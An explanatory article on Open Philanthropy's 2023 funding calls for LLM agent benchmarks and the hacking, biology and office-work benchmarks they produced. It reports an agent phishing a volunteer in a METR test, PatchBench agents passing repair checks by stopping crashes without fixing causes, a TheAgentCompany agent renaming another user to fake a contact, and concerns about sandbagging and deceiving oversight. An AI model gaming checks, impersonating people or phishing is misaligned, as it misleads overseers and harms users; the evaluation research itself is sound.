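# Open Philanthropy's 2023 requests for proposals on LLM agent benchmarks and real-world LLM impacts

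## What the two calls asked for, and why

In November 2023 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy issued two requests for proposals, or calls, which publicly invited applications for funding. Both concerned large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The benchmark call offered grants for tests of LLM agents, which are LLMs that can take actions such as browsing the web or running code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. The impacts call offered grants for nearly any other research that might show how LLMs would affect the world over the next few years. Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark call after granting $25 million and the impacts call after granting $2 million.

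Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, launched in 2014. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Ajeya Cotra wrote most of both calls. She joined as a research analyst in July 2016 (Open Philanthropy, *Ajeya Cotra*) and began making grants for technical AI safety research only in November 2022, a year before the calls went out.

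### A dispute that existing tests could not settle

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was better than most people had expected, and experts drew opposite conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy wrote in the benchmark call that some now predicted agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers had urged readers to take that possibility seriously. Other experts thought that hype and narrow tests had exaggerated what LLMs could do, and they expected LLMs to have a modest effect on a few sectors before running into fundamental limits. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence.

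Benchmarks at the time were little help. Most, such as MMLU (exam questions from dozens of academic subjects) and MATH (competition mathematics), graded a chatbot's answers to self-contained questions. A few tested agents, but some of those used text adventures or video games, and nobody could say what a good score in a game implied about an agent's ability to do a job. Most of the others used small tasks on the web. WebArena, one of the better known, has 812 tasks, typically ones like finding the café nearest a university library or canceling an order. Even a perfect score on WebArena would not show how close an agent was to replacing an office worker.

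There was also some evidence that the two camps already agreed about scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which subject experts and practised forecasters debated the chances of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy pointed out that the sceptical and the worried experts there gave the same forecasts for MATH and MMLU. If two people can agree on every future score and still disagree about whether AI will cause a disaster, more scores of the same kind won't resolve their disagreement. The two camps lacked a test whose result both would interpret the same way.

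Cotra later discussed why the argument is so hard to settle in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on global problems. People who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year despite the arrival of electricity, television and computers, while people who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth itself sped up. The first group thinks the second is repeating a promise of revolution that has been made many times, and the second thinks the first assumes bottlenecks without checking them. If she is right, a benchmark can resolve only part of the disagreement, because a sceptic whose doubts concern factories, regulators and slow customers can accept that an agent writes excellent software and still expect 2% growth.

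### What a benchmark had to do

Open Philanthropy wanted warning of three kinds of large-scale impact. Agents might replace or outperform people in professions that make up a large share of the labour market. They might become capable enough to steal or destroy billions of dollars in value, kill thousands of people or spread technologies such as bioweapons if they aimed to. They might also hugely accelerate research and development, especially AI research, by automating the steps that had been bottlenecks.

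The call defined an LLM agent as a language model joined to a program. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out (using a browser or command line if necessary) and reports the outcome, and the model chooses again. The program also handles tasks such as storing what the agent has done and seen. A chatbot can draft a short Python script, but an agent can also write tests for it, run them, read the errors, look something up and try again. The same loop makes misuse more serious. A chatbot can attempt advice on how to steal someone's identity, whereas a capable agent could carry out the theft itself.

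Applicants had to produce a set of tasks and results from at least one agent on them. In each task, the agent had to pursue an objective by interacting with something outside itself, which could include people. In one of the call's examples, the agent would have to prepare a nice meal for four, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and within two hours, by ordering the ingredients online and hiring a human to cook.

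A good deal was ineligible:

- better designs for agents, with existing benchmarks used only to show that the designs work;
- tests of a bare LLM that answers a prompt with text;
- tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests when users try to trick them, and tests of AI systems' values, ethics or fairness;
- useful applications, such as tools for doctors or translation for less common languages;
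- trials, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, which belonged under the impacts call.

Most of these exclusions follow from Open Philanthropy's decision to fund only capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do rather than what it is inclined to do. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how competently an agent performs a task when it doesn't refuse. Some researchers had argued that capability and inclination can't be cleanly separated, because companies won't deploy an agent that strangers can easily trick. Open Philanthropy called this argument plausible but still excluded tests of how easily an agent can be tricked.

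The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, explained the focus on agents by noting that most stories in which AI causes a catastrophe depend on systems that pursue goals on their own, and that evaluators had especially neglected this ability. Timing was another reason. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that only a couple of agent benchmarks existed in late 2023, and that it seemed time to stop giving LLMs multiple-choice tests and start giving them real work, such as booking a flight or getting a piece of software to run.

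### The three Cs

Open Philanthropy would favour eligible projects with what it called the three Cs: construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

Construct validity is a term from psychological testing for how closely a test measures what it claims to measure. In the call's example, a researcher asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, but someone miserable may give a high answer out of embarrassment, and to that extent the question measures something other than well-being. Open Philanthropy wanted the benchmarks to measure how much impact LLM agents would have on the real world in the near future, so it preferred tasks that come up in real professions or real crimes, in settings as realistic as possible. It allowed games but held them to a higher standard, because enthusiasts and sceptics would draw very different conclusions from the same skill at chess.

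The second property concerned the hardest tasks in the set. Ideally, a wide range of researchers would agree, before seeing any results, that an agent able to do them would have a massive economic effect or pose massive risks. As an example, the call cited Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had proposed replacing the Turing test with an instruction to make a million dollars. Most people would take seriously an agent that could start an online business and do that unaided. The call's working threshold was lower, requiring at least one task that would take a typical human expert, in a fairly common and lucrative profession, a few hours or more. Anthropic had set a similar level, roughly two to eight hours of an expert's time, for the tests in its own safety policy. Even this threshold was a preference, and Open Philanthropy said it might fund some easier benchmarks, depending on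 the proposals it received.

On a continuous scale, scores should climb fairly steadily as agents improve. Several benchmarks had instead jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time. The best score on MATH rose from about 5% in 2021 to over 50% by the middle of 2022, a level professional forecasters had not expected until 2025. A benchmark whose scores stay near zero until systems have almost gained the ability gives no useful warning. Soon afterwards it reaches saturation, where the best systems all score so high that the test no longer separates them.

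Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it did not know how to guarantee steady progress, but its main suggestion was partial credit. Megan Kinniment and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, had asked an agent built on GPT-4 to phish a volunteer by tricking them into giving up a password. The agent researched its target online and wrote a reasonable email, but the fake web page it built looked unconvincing. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the agent would get no credit for the steps it did well. METR's team graded tasks as complete, partially complete or incomplete, and Open Philanthropy's call included suggestions for finer scoring. Experts could rate how close the agent came on a scale from 0 to 100. A human could step in whenever the agent got stuck, and the score would depend on the number of interventions. Or testers could start the agent with part of the work already done and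 see whether it finished.

Benchmark builders could also include easier tasks, from changing one small feature of a program to reorganising a large codebase, or choose tasks with no natural limit on performance. Most tasks in MLAgentBench, an earlier benchmark, involve improving another piece of software, often with no obvious limit to how much better the software can get.

In exchange, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up things that benchmark builders usually value. A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. Scoring could rely on human judgement, and the same agent could get different results on different days. Ten or twenty tasks would be enough. Open Philanthropy accepted all this because tasks that resemble real jobs tend to be expensive, involve other people and lack an answer key. For example, according to *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts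 of LLMs*, whether LLMs have overtaken call-centre workers depends on what the customers prefer.

These concessions make the three Cs harder to meet. With ten tasks, each marked pass or fail, one extra success raises the score by ten percentage points, so the score on a short benchmark moves in large jumps unless tasks earn partial credit. The reliance on human judgement is harder to fix. A sceptic and a believer can disagree about whether a fake login page would fool anyone, and the benchmarks were meant to reduce such disagreements.

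### The impacts call

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that benchmarks consistently overestimate real-world performance because they are clean and contained while the world is messy, so she wanted a second kind of evidence. Open Philanthropy's second request for proposals, on the real-world impacts of systems built from LLMs, was therefore much broader and vaguer than the first. It mostly lists projects that might make a strong proposal, including randomized controlled trials (experiments that randomly assign people or tasks to conditions, here with or without AI help), opinion polls and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in forecasts of what would happen in the world if agents reached a given benchmark score, which would have connected the two calls.

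Open Philanthropy expected proposals on real-world impacts to vary more than benchmark proposals in how well they served its priorities. It therefore warned applicants that it expected to reject more of these proposals and to take longer over the ones it funded. It advised anyone whose idea fitted the benchmark call to apply there instead.

### Dates and money

The two calls began as a single four-page draft that Cotra wrote in late July and early August 2023, covering agent benchmarks, trials, polls and forecasts. She split it in two after further work. Cotra (2023) announced both calls on 10 November in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers could apply, as could companies seeking restricted grants. There was no deadline, and reviewers would take applications as they arrived. A webinar followed on 29 November. Open Philanthropy expected to give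 each benchmark project between $300,000 and $3 million over six months to two years, including the cost of running the models.

On 5 April 2024 Open Philanthropy replaced full proposals for the impacts call with expressions of interest of at most 300 words. The same notice said it would suspend the call on 3 May to focus on other priorities. It later described the call as "closed" rather than on "hiatus" and gave the total as $2 million. The benchmark call stayed open until 26 July 2024 and reached $25 million. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a successor call on capability evaluations.

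Open Philanthropy awarded twelve times as much funding through the benchmark call as through the impacts call. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this was due to demand. Many academics already wanted to work on agents, so the benchmark call drew a lot of applications, while the impacts call drew far fewer because good measurements outside benchmarks are harder to think of. Demand probably explains most of the difference. But Open Philanthropy had also steered applicants towards the benchmark call, warned that it was more likely to reject proposals to the impacts call, and closed the impacts call after less than six months because it had other things to do. The impacts call's small total therefore reflects the funder's priorities as well as a shortage of ideas.

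### Does better measurement speed up AI?

Many people who worry about AI objected to the whole plan because measuring what agents can do may help companies build better ones. A benchmark that shows an agent doing valuable work can attract investors, and engineers can use it to improve the agent by changing the design, running the test again and keeping whatever raises the score. In their view, anything that brings very powerful AI closer does harm if the world isn't ready for it.

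Cotra accepted the premise. She thought that acceleration was bad, other things being equal, and she expected the work she was about to fund to shorten the time until AI surpasses humans. But she replied that two benefits outweighed this. If powerful AI was near, good measurements would convince people who doubted it. They would also allow precautions to be tied to abilities, so that a developer would have to add safeguards once its model passed a certain test. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher and Cotra's husband, had defended a similar position that summer, offering what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* adds that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk by keeping a benchmark private.

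None of these people could calculate the answer, and Cotra worried in particular about the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each act alone, the one who most overrates the benefits is the most likely to act, even if nearly everyone else thinks it a mistake. So before launching the plan, she sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had spent several years working full-time to reduce existential risk from AI. She asked them to answer by 8 September 2023, and 30 did. Leaving aside what else she might do with her time and money, 11 called the plan positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and none called it negative. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn.

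Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, was among the four with no idea. He saw a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. He thought even accurate evaluations might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities once they were found. He would rather have seen the effort go into hard limits on the current kind of AI and into alternatives to it. The lack of a plan is a more fundamental objection than the worry about speed, because Cotra's second benefit depends on someone acting on the warning.

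Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought a $5 million grant to train a leading model across many game environments would be bad, but that smaller projects adjusting existing models for less than $1 million were probably good on balance. The published benchmark call partly addresses his concern by excluding projects whose main aim is a better agent, though people with that aim can still apply. A critic complained in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* that at least two of the benchmark grants, one of them worth just over $1 million, had gone to professors who develop agents.

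Even if all 17 people who never answered the survey had been opposed, the count would have been 25 in favour and 18 against out of 47, still a narrow majority for going ahead. The choice of the 47 is a bigger reason for caution. Cotra picked them herself. She tried to cover academics, company staff, policy people and the pessimists around Soares's institute, and she invited suggestions for groups she had missed. But the respondents who agreed to be named include Christiano and at least two of her colleagues at Open Philanthropy, as well as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Respondents also had some reason to agree with her, because her invitation opened with her own conclusion that the benefits outweighed the harm, and she controlled a large share of the money in a small field.

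The survey still works fairly well for her stated purpose, which was to learn whether most informed people in her own community would stop her if they could. A result of 25 to 1 is hard to explain by a leading email. It is much weaker evidence that the plan was good, because these people share many assumptions and might share a mistake. They were also judging the single summer draft, before it became two calls.

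### The conflict of interest over METR

Cotra could not fund METR, the organisation whose work most resembled what she wanted to fund. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded. When Cotra published the survey results in November 2023, she stated that ARC Evals was not eligible to apply because she was married to the head of its parent organisation. Open Philanthropy also disclosed the marriage in a footnote to the benchmark call.

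The bar applied to funding, and METR still shaped the call. Cotra's survey invitation described the aim as measurements similar to ARC Evals' recent work. Open Philanthropy listed METR's tasks among its examples of the benchmarks it wanted, took its phishing example from METR's paper, and recommended METR's software and standard task format to applicants. It also thanked Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for comments on a draft. An innocent explanation is that very few groups had tested agents on hard tasks by 2023, so any competent call would have relied on METR. Even so, Cotra had $25 million to grant and was encouraging other researchers to adopt the methods of an organisation with close ties to her husband.

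Christiano was also a technical adviser to METR and a member of its board, but has since left both positions, according to METR's page *Paul Christiano*. METR's list of supporters, which it does not present as complete, includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving. Cotra has since joined METR's technical staff, where she assesses the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, according to its page *Ajeya Cotra*.

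## Benchmarks of hacking and biology research

Open Philanthropy's benchmark call led to at least six grants for tests of hacking and biology research. The grants totaled about $10.9 million, more than two fifths of the call's $25 million, and five of the six were for hacking tests.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research and development |
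| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity; led by Percy Liang |
| New York University, with New Foundry | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations; led by Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity; led by Yizheng Chen |
| University of Illinois | $800,000 | Hacking; led by Daniel Kang |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Cyberoffence; led by Paul Bricman |

Hacking suited the call unusually well because it is real work with serious consequences, and a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded, which is rarely possible for office work or science.

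### Cybench

The best-known result of these grants is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), from Liang's group at Stanford. Its 40 tasks come from four capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024, in which teams raced to find weaknesses in software and recover a secret string, the "flag". Earlier benchmarks had used contests for school and university students, but Zhang and colleagues wanted professional ones. For each task, the agent receives a description and some files, runs commands on a Linux machine and submits an answer, which a program compares with the flag.

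Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding the work. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024. The paper came out the next month, so the project was presumably well advanced by the time of the formal award.

Competition organisers usually assign points to each challenge in advance, based on how hard they expect it to be. Zhang and colleagues instead measured difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took. Their tasks range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. This makes an agent's score understandable to outsiders. First solve time is still a rough measure, because a task that took the fastest team in a large contest 11 minutes might take an ordinary professional much longer. Zhang and colleagues also warn that times from different competitions are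 hard to compare.

To give partial credit, Zhang and colleagues split each task into a series of questions that lead to the flag. In one task with five questions, the agent must first identify the file that exposes the login details, then the file that contains the faulty check, and so on until it must give the flag itself. They report three scores. The unguided score counts flags that the agent captured without the intermediate questions. The guided score counts flags that it captured after working through the questions. The subtask score is the share of all the questions that it answered correctly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got one question wrong in the example task but still found the flag, so it earned full marks on the guided score and 80% on the subtask score.

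The team tested eight models. These were the four with the highest unguided scores:

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes. With 40 tasks, each flag is worth 2.5 percentage points, so only three flags separated the best model from o1-preview. The subtask scores varied much more, from 8.2% to 46.8%, and put o1-preview first. Open Philanthropy had wanted a finer scale like this. But the subtask questions also tell the agent which steps to take, and working out the steps is a large part of hacking.

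The test conditions also contributed to the low scores. Each agent had one attempt and, without guidance, at most 15 actions. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts and a more capable terminal, its unguided score rose to 20%, and with guidance it solved a task that had taken humans just over two hours.

Zhang and colleagues released all their code and tasks. They conceded that this might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents, the same objection Cotra had faced over the whole plan. They argued that defenders need such tools too, that other groups had already released similar ones, and that current agents could not complete difficult attacks, though this last argument weakens as models improve.

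Publication also made Cybench less reliable over time. In 2024, nearly half the tasks were newer than the training data of every tested model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The competitions have published detailed solutions, and a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on all of them. Researchers still use Cybench. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes running six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on Cybench and three similar collections, with two AI judges reading the record of each attempt. This review is a sensible precaution because a captured flag alone no longer shows that the agent worked out the solution.

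### Attacking and repairing real software

Kang's group at Illinois thought capture-the-flag puzzles were too far removed from real attacks, so it built *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) from 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications. All had appeared in the US government's public vulnerability database, rated "critical", within about six weeks in 2024. The agent attacks a working copy of the application in a sealed environment and succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, such as taking the site offline or logging in as its administrator. It receives a short public description of the flaw in the easier setting but has to find a flaw itself in the harder one.

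Each task took between 5 and 24 hours of human work to set up, but running the whole benchmark cost less than $100. Open Philanthropy had been prepared to fund tests that cost far more to run. Zhu and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy with part of their funding, alongside Schmidt Sciences, and thank the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, for helping to develop the benchmark.

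They tried three agents, all built on GPT-4o. Given a description of the flaw and five attempts, the Cybench agent succeeded on 2.5% of tasks and a better-equipped team of agents on about 13%. The model was the same, so the fivefold difference came from the program and tools around it. (The paper's results section gives a best score of 25% in this setting, but its introduction gives 13%, and a list of published results in *CyberEvolver* (2026) has no original score above 12.5%.)

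In February 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the same list. Some of that 90% may reflect lenient scoring, because OpenAI used the first version of the benchmark, and a later audit found faults in how that version judged success. Version 2.0 included fixes, and version 2.1 replaced one of the success criteria. Even so, scores rose from about 13% to 90% in 11 months, leaving very little room for improvement, and Open Philanthropy had hoped to avoid jumps of that kind.

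Chen's group at Maryland, which Open Philanthropy funded for two years, worked on defence. In UMIACS's *Evaluating the Use of LLM Agents to Provide Better Software Security* (2024), Chen described a plan to test the full sequence of finding, analysing and repairing a flaw, using problems whose solutions the models could not have memorised. The repair part of the plan closely matches a benchmark Chen's group released in September 2026, so the grant probably paid for at least some of the work on that benchmark.

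Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, began with an existing benchmark of 300 repair tasks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of them. The usual check for such a repair is to feed the program the one input known to crash it and see whether it still crashes. Shen and colleagues found two reasons to distrust the result:

- About a quarter of the agents' repairs closely resembled the ones that human developers had published years earlier. The agents may have remembered them, although a simple flaw may have only one obvious repair.
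- Agents often stopped the crash without fixing its cause. In 92 tasks the developers had repaired code outside the chain of functions that was running at the moment of the crash. In 64% of those cases Codex changed a function in that chain anyway, and still passed.

PatchBench has 213 tasks, all with causes that lie outside that chain. The team moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the code around them so that agents could not rely on memory. They also tested each repair with many crashing inputs and checked that the program still worked normally. The three best agents passed more than 97% of tasks on the single-input check. They passed 75% to 82% with more crashing inputs, and about half when the program also had to keep working. Averaged over 11 agents, the single-input check overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. No agent solved 67 of the tasks.

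Automatic scoring was much of the field's appeal, but in repair work a plausible automatic check nearly doubled the agents' apparent ability. Other hacking tests may overstate ability in the same way.

Less public information is available about the New York University and Straumli projects. Other researchers created NYU CTF Bench, a well-known set of hacking challenges, so it should not be credited to Open Philanthropy's grant to Leader, Zhao and He. A hacking benchmark can be useful without being public, and Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that testers had used some tasks privately.

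### LAB-Bench and its successor

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to build semi-autonomous AI scientists, received its grant in March 2024, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. It released LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) the same year. The questions cover practical parts of a biologist's work: finding results in the literature, reading figures and tables, searching databases, working out why a laboratory procedure failed, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments.

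LAB-Bench is a multiple-choice test, despite the word "agent" in its full name. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same researchers, explains that this format made grading easier. It also lists other concessions, such as giving the model the relevant figure directly when a working scientist would have to find it in a paper. LAB-Bench therefore fits poorly with a call that excluded tests of a bare LLM answering a prompt with text. However, some categories were hard largely because they called for search tools or DNA software, which an agent could use but a bare model could not. Still, Open Philanthropy's description of the grant mentions testing large language models but not agents, and the funder seems to have stretched its rule for a good applicant.

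Models' scores on LAB-Bench rose quickly. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released seven months after the grant, matched or beat human performance in two of five categories. Later models beat the human score on the cloning questions, which had been among the hardest, although Laurent and colleagues caution that the human comparison for that category has known weaknesses. Database questions remained difficult for models.

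The successor, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks and requires written answers. What the original left out is clearest in the figure and table questions, which now come in three versions. In the first, the model sees only the figure or table. In the second, it receives the whole paper, and in the third, it gets only the question and must find the paper itself. Models did well when given just the image, worse with the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper. The new cloning tasks require the model to design an entire procedure, which a program checks by simulation. Another new category asks the model to explain why experts excluded certain studies from a medical review.

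Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the kind of task. Laurent and colleagues tested models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may well score higher. Search and code tools helped a lot with literature questions and DNA sequences. They also helped with papers' supplementary files, but models remained weak on those files and on databases even with tools.

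LABBench2 is closer to the kind of benchmark Open Philanthropy requested, though still some way from it. Most tasks end in a short answer, and the team ran the models both with and without tools. There are only 14 cloning tasks, so each one changes that category's score by about seven percentage points. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test laboratory work, projects with unclear goals or anything that takes days or weeks. Most of the team works at the company Edison Scientific, and the paper's acknowledgements list no funder, so Open Philanthropy's grant may not have paid for the benchmark.

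### Use in pre-deployment testing

Governments began using the two main academic benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, within months of their publication in summer 2024. Late that year, the US AISI and its British counterpart used both to help test the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

Open Philanthropy cited this in its 2025 call as evidence that benchmarks funded through the 2023 call were already in use. The original note also named METR's tasks as an example, which implied that METR had received a grant. The later version, on Coefficient Giving's website, names only LAB-Bench and Cybench. The first wording was probably a mistake, since Cotra had publicly ruled METR out.

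AI companies also used the benchmarks. OpenAI wrote its own version of LAB-Bench's laboratory-procedure questions, with written answers instead of multiple choice, and later used CVE-Bench to test GPT-5.3-Codex. Laurent and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 for LAB-Bench results.

If a model fails easy hacking puzzles despite a serious effort to help it succeed, it probably can't carry out a major cyberattack, but a model that solves them all may or may not be able to. By 2025, models were improving fast enough to make the second case more pressing.

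### The 2025 call on capability evaluations

Catherine Brewer drafted Open Philanthropy's second call on the subject with Alex Lawsen. It opened with the judgment that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play. By then, 16 companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Many policy proposals relied on "if-then" promises, which tie precautions to test results, as Cotra had hoped in 2023, and therefore depend on the quality of the tests.

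Brewer and Lawsen concluded from the first round that some tests, such as LAB-Bench, were already close to saturation, and that some didn't directly test for dangerous abilities. Cybench measures skills that a serious attacker would need, but it doesn't directly test whether an agent can discover an unknown flaw in well-defended software. LAB-Bench doesn't test whether a model could help with a biology project from start to finish. Open Philanthropy now wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that the model could cause serious harm.

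This led to much harder requirements. In 2023 a task that took an expert a few hours had been enough. In 2025 Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. (It cited Cybench as a model of difficulty, writing that its hardest tasks take humans days, although the longest first solve time is just under 25 hours.) It also dropped its broad interest in economic effects and limited new benchmarks to abilities that bear on global catastrophe:

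- carrying out AI research;
- adapting to unfamiliar and hostile environments;
- undermining human oversight, for example by deception;
- conducting a cyberattack from beginning to end.

Open Philanthropy still required construct validity, but a continuous scale, one of the three Cs in 2023, became a bonus. That is a trade-off, because without partial credit such hard tasks may give little early warning. Open Philanthropy accepted that separate subtasks help distinguish weak systems, but it wanted high scores to require the agent to work out and connect the steps unaided. Cybench's unguided score would meet that standard, but its guided questions would not.

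The other two parts of the call paid for areas that the 2023 call had mostly left to applicants. One was the science of evaluation: how to predict the next model's abilities, how much better prompts and tools can raise a score, and how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Given the fivefold gap between agents on CVE-Bench, a tester who had tried only the weakest would have badly underestimated the model. The other was access for outside testers. Open Philanthropy expected companies to tighten security around their models, and it sought ways, such as cryptographic proofs, for outsiders to verify test results without handling the model.

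Grants under the 2025 call would typically range from $200,000 to $5 million, compared with $300,000 to $3 million in 2023. Applicants had until 1 April 2025 to send a short expression of interest, and the call has since closed. Separately, in March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $37,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well experts perform on SecureBio's virology test (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*). The 2025 call had encouraged human comparisons of this kind.

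A commenter named Søren doubted that harder tests were worth funding. Responding to *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, the forum post that announced Open Philanthropy's call, Søren dismissed the companies' safety frameworks as "safety-washing" and argued that nobody could base a decision on tests like Cybench or RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research tasks. The post's author replied that both were useful if imperfect proxies that companies and policymakers were already using, but that they would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. This addresses the claim that such tests contain no useful evidence, but it is a weaker response to the complaint about the frameworks, which is close to Soares's earlier objection that nobody had a workable plan for acting on the results. The post's author also said that companies were not the main audience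 and that voluntary frameworks should not govern these decisions in the long run, which leaves the decisions to governments.

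## Benchmarks of software, office work, research and forecasting

Open Philanthropy listed the replacement of human workers first among the large-scale impacts it wanted warning of. But more than half of the benchmark money with a known recipient went to tests of hacking and biology. At least eleven other grants, totaling about $8.5 million, paid for tests of software engineering, office work, research and forecasting.

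| Recipient | Amount | Subject of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting scientific research |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research |
| Princeton University | $1,045,620 | Software engineering; led by Karthik Narasimhan |
| Stanford University | $880,000 | Ideas for machine learning research; led by Tatsunori Hashimoto |
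| Princeton University | $863,143 | AI research; led by Arvind Narayanan |
| Boston University | $756,396 | Academic machine learning research; led by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster |
| FutureSearch | $606,600 | Forecasting geopolitical events |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web-based office and software work; led by Graham Neubig |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science; led by Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke |
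| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Speeding up AI research |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Forecasting, with Jacob Steinhardt's lab |

Kenney founded the Algorithmic Research Group, so his two awards for the same purpose total about $1.45 million. Open Philanthropy had already supported the group in September 2023, two months before the call opened.

With the six hacking and biology grants, this makes 17 awards worth about $19.3 million, leaving roughly $5.7 million of the announced $25 million unaccounted for. Some grants may have no public entry, and some entries may not mention the call. For example, Open Philanthropy's entry for the Hashimoto grant gives only the general focus area. The link to the call appears in a copy on a third-party database, Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*.

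Only the grants to Narasimhan, Neubig and the Cambridge team concern ordinary jobs. They total $2.1 million, about 11% of the known funding. Tests of AI research received nearly twice as much, $3.9 million across five grants. The difference may reflect who applied, since AI researchers know their own job best.

### An imaginary software company

Open Philanthropy funded Neubig to test LLMs on web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) set such tasks in an imaginary software start-up. They acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support, and their subtitle repeats the phrase about consequential real-world tasks from its request for proposals.

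The agent has a computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line. It can reach four internal websites: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for tracking projects and RocketChat for messages. Other LLMs play its colleagues on RocketChat, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours creating the 175 tasks, including more than ten hours each on some of the harder ones.

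In one finance task, the agent has to complete part of a US tax form for research credits. It must gather figures from two data files, read the official instructions and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. The agent earns five points if all 16 answers on the form are correct and three for consulting the director. Simple programs check most such steps, and an LLM grades those that are too open-ended for a program.

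Xu and colleagues report both the share of tasks fully completed and a score that includes partial credit:

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ if the agent earned every point

One software task is worth six points: one for copying a database program's code, three for building the program and two for getting it running as a server. An agent that builds the program but can't start it earns four of the six points and scores 33%. If it also starts the server, it scores 100%.

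The developer who adapted ten of the tasks for Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, part of a public collection of AI tests, suspected an error on the original leaderboard because an agent with seven of eight points had scored only 44%. That score is correct under this rule. The developer also found more serious faults in the scoring programs. Some reject correct answers over small differences in formatting, and others require results that the task instructions don't mention. If those faults are common among the other 165 tasks, agents perform somewhat better than their scores indicate.

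In December 2024 the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues later added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30% for about $4 per task. Agents did better on software engineering than on data science, administration and finance, where many models completed no tasks. Most people would find software engineering harder than the other three. Xu and colleagues suspect that AI developers have concentrated on coding, for which there is plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private.

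Some of the failures would be odd in a human employee. The main agent often got stuck on a welcome pop-up in ownCloud because it couldn't click the "x". In another task, a colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, but it treated the task as finished without contacting her. When an agent couldn't find the person it needed on RocketChat, it changed another user's name to that person's.

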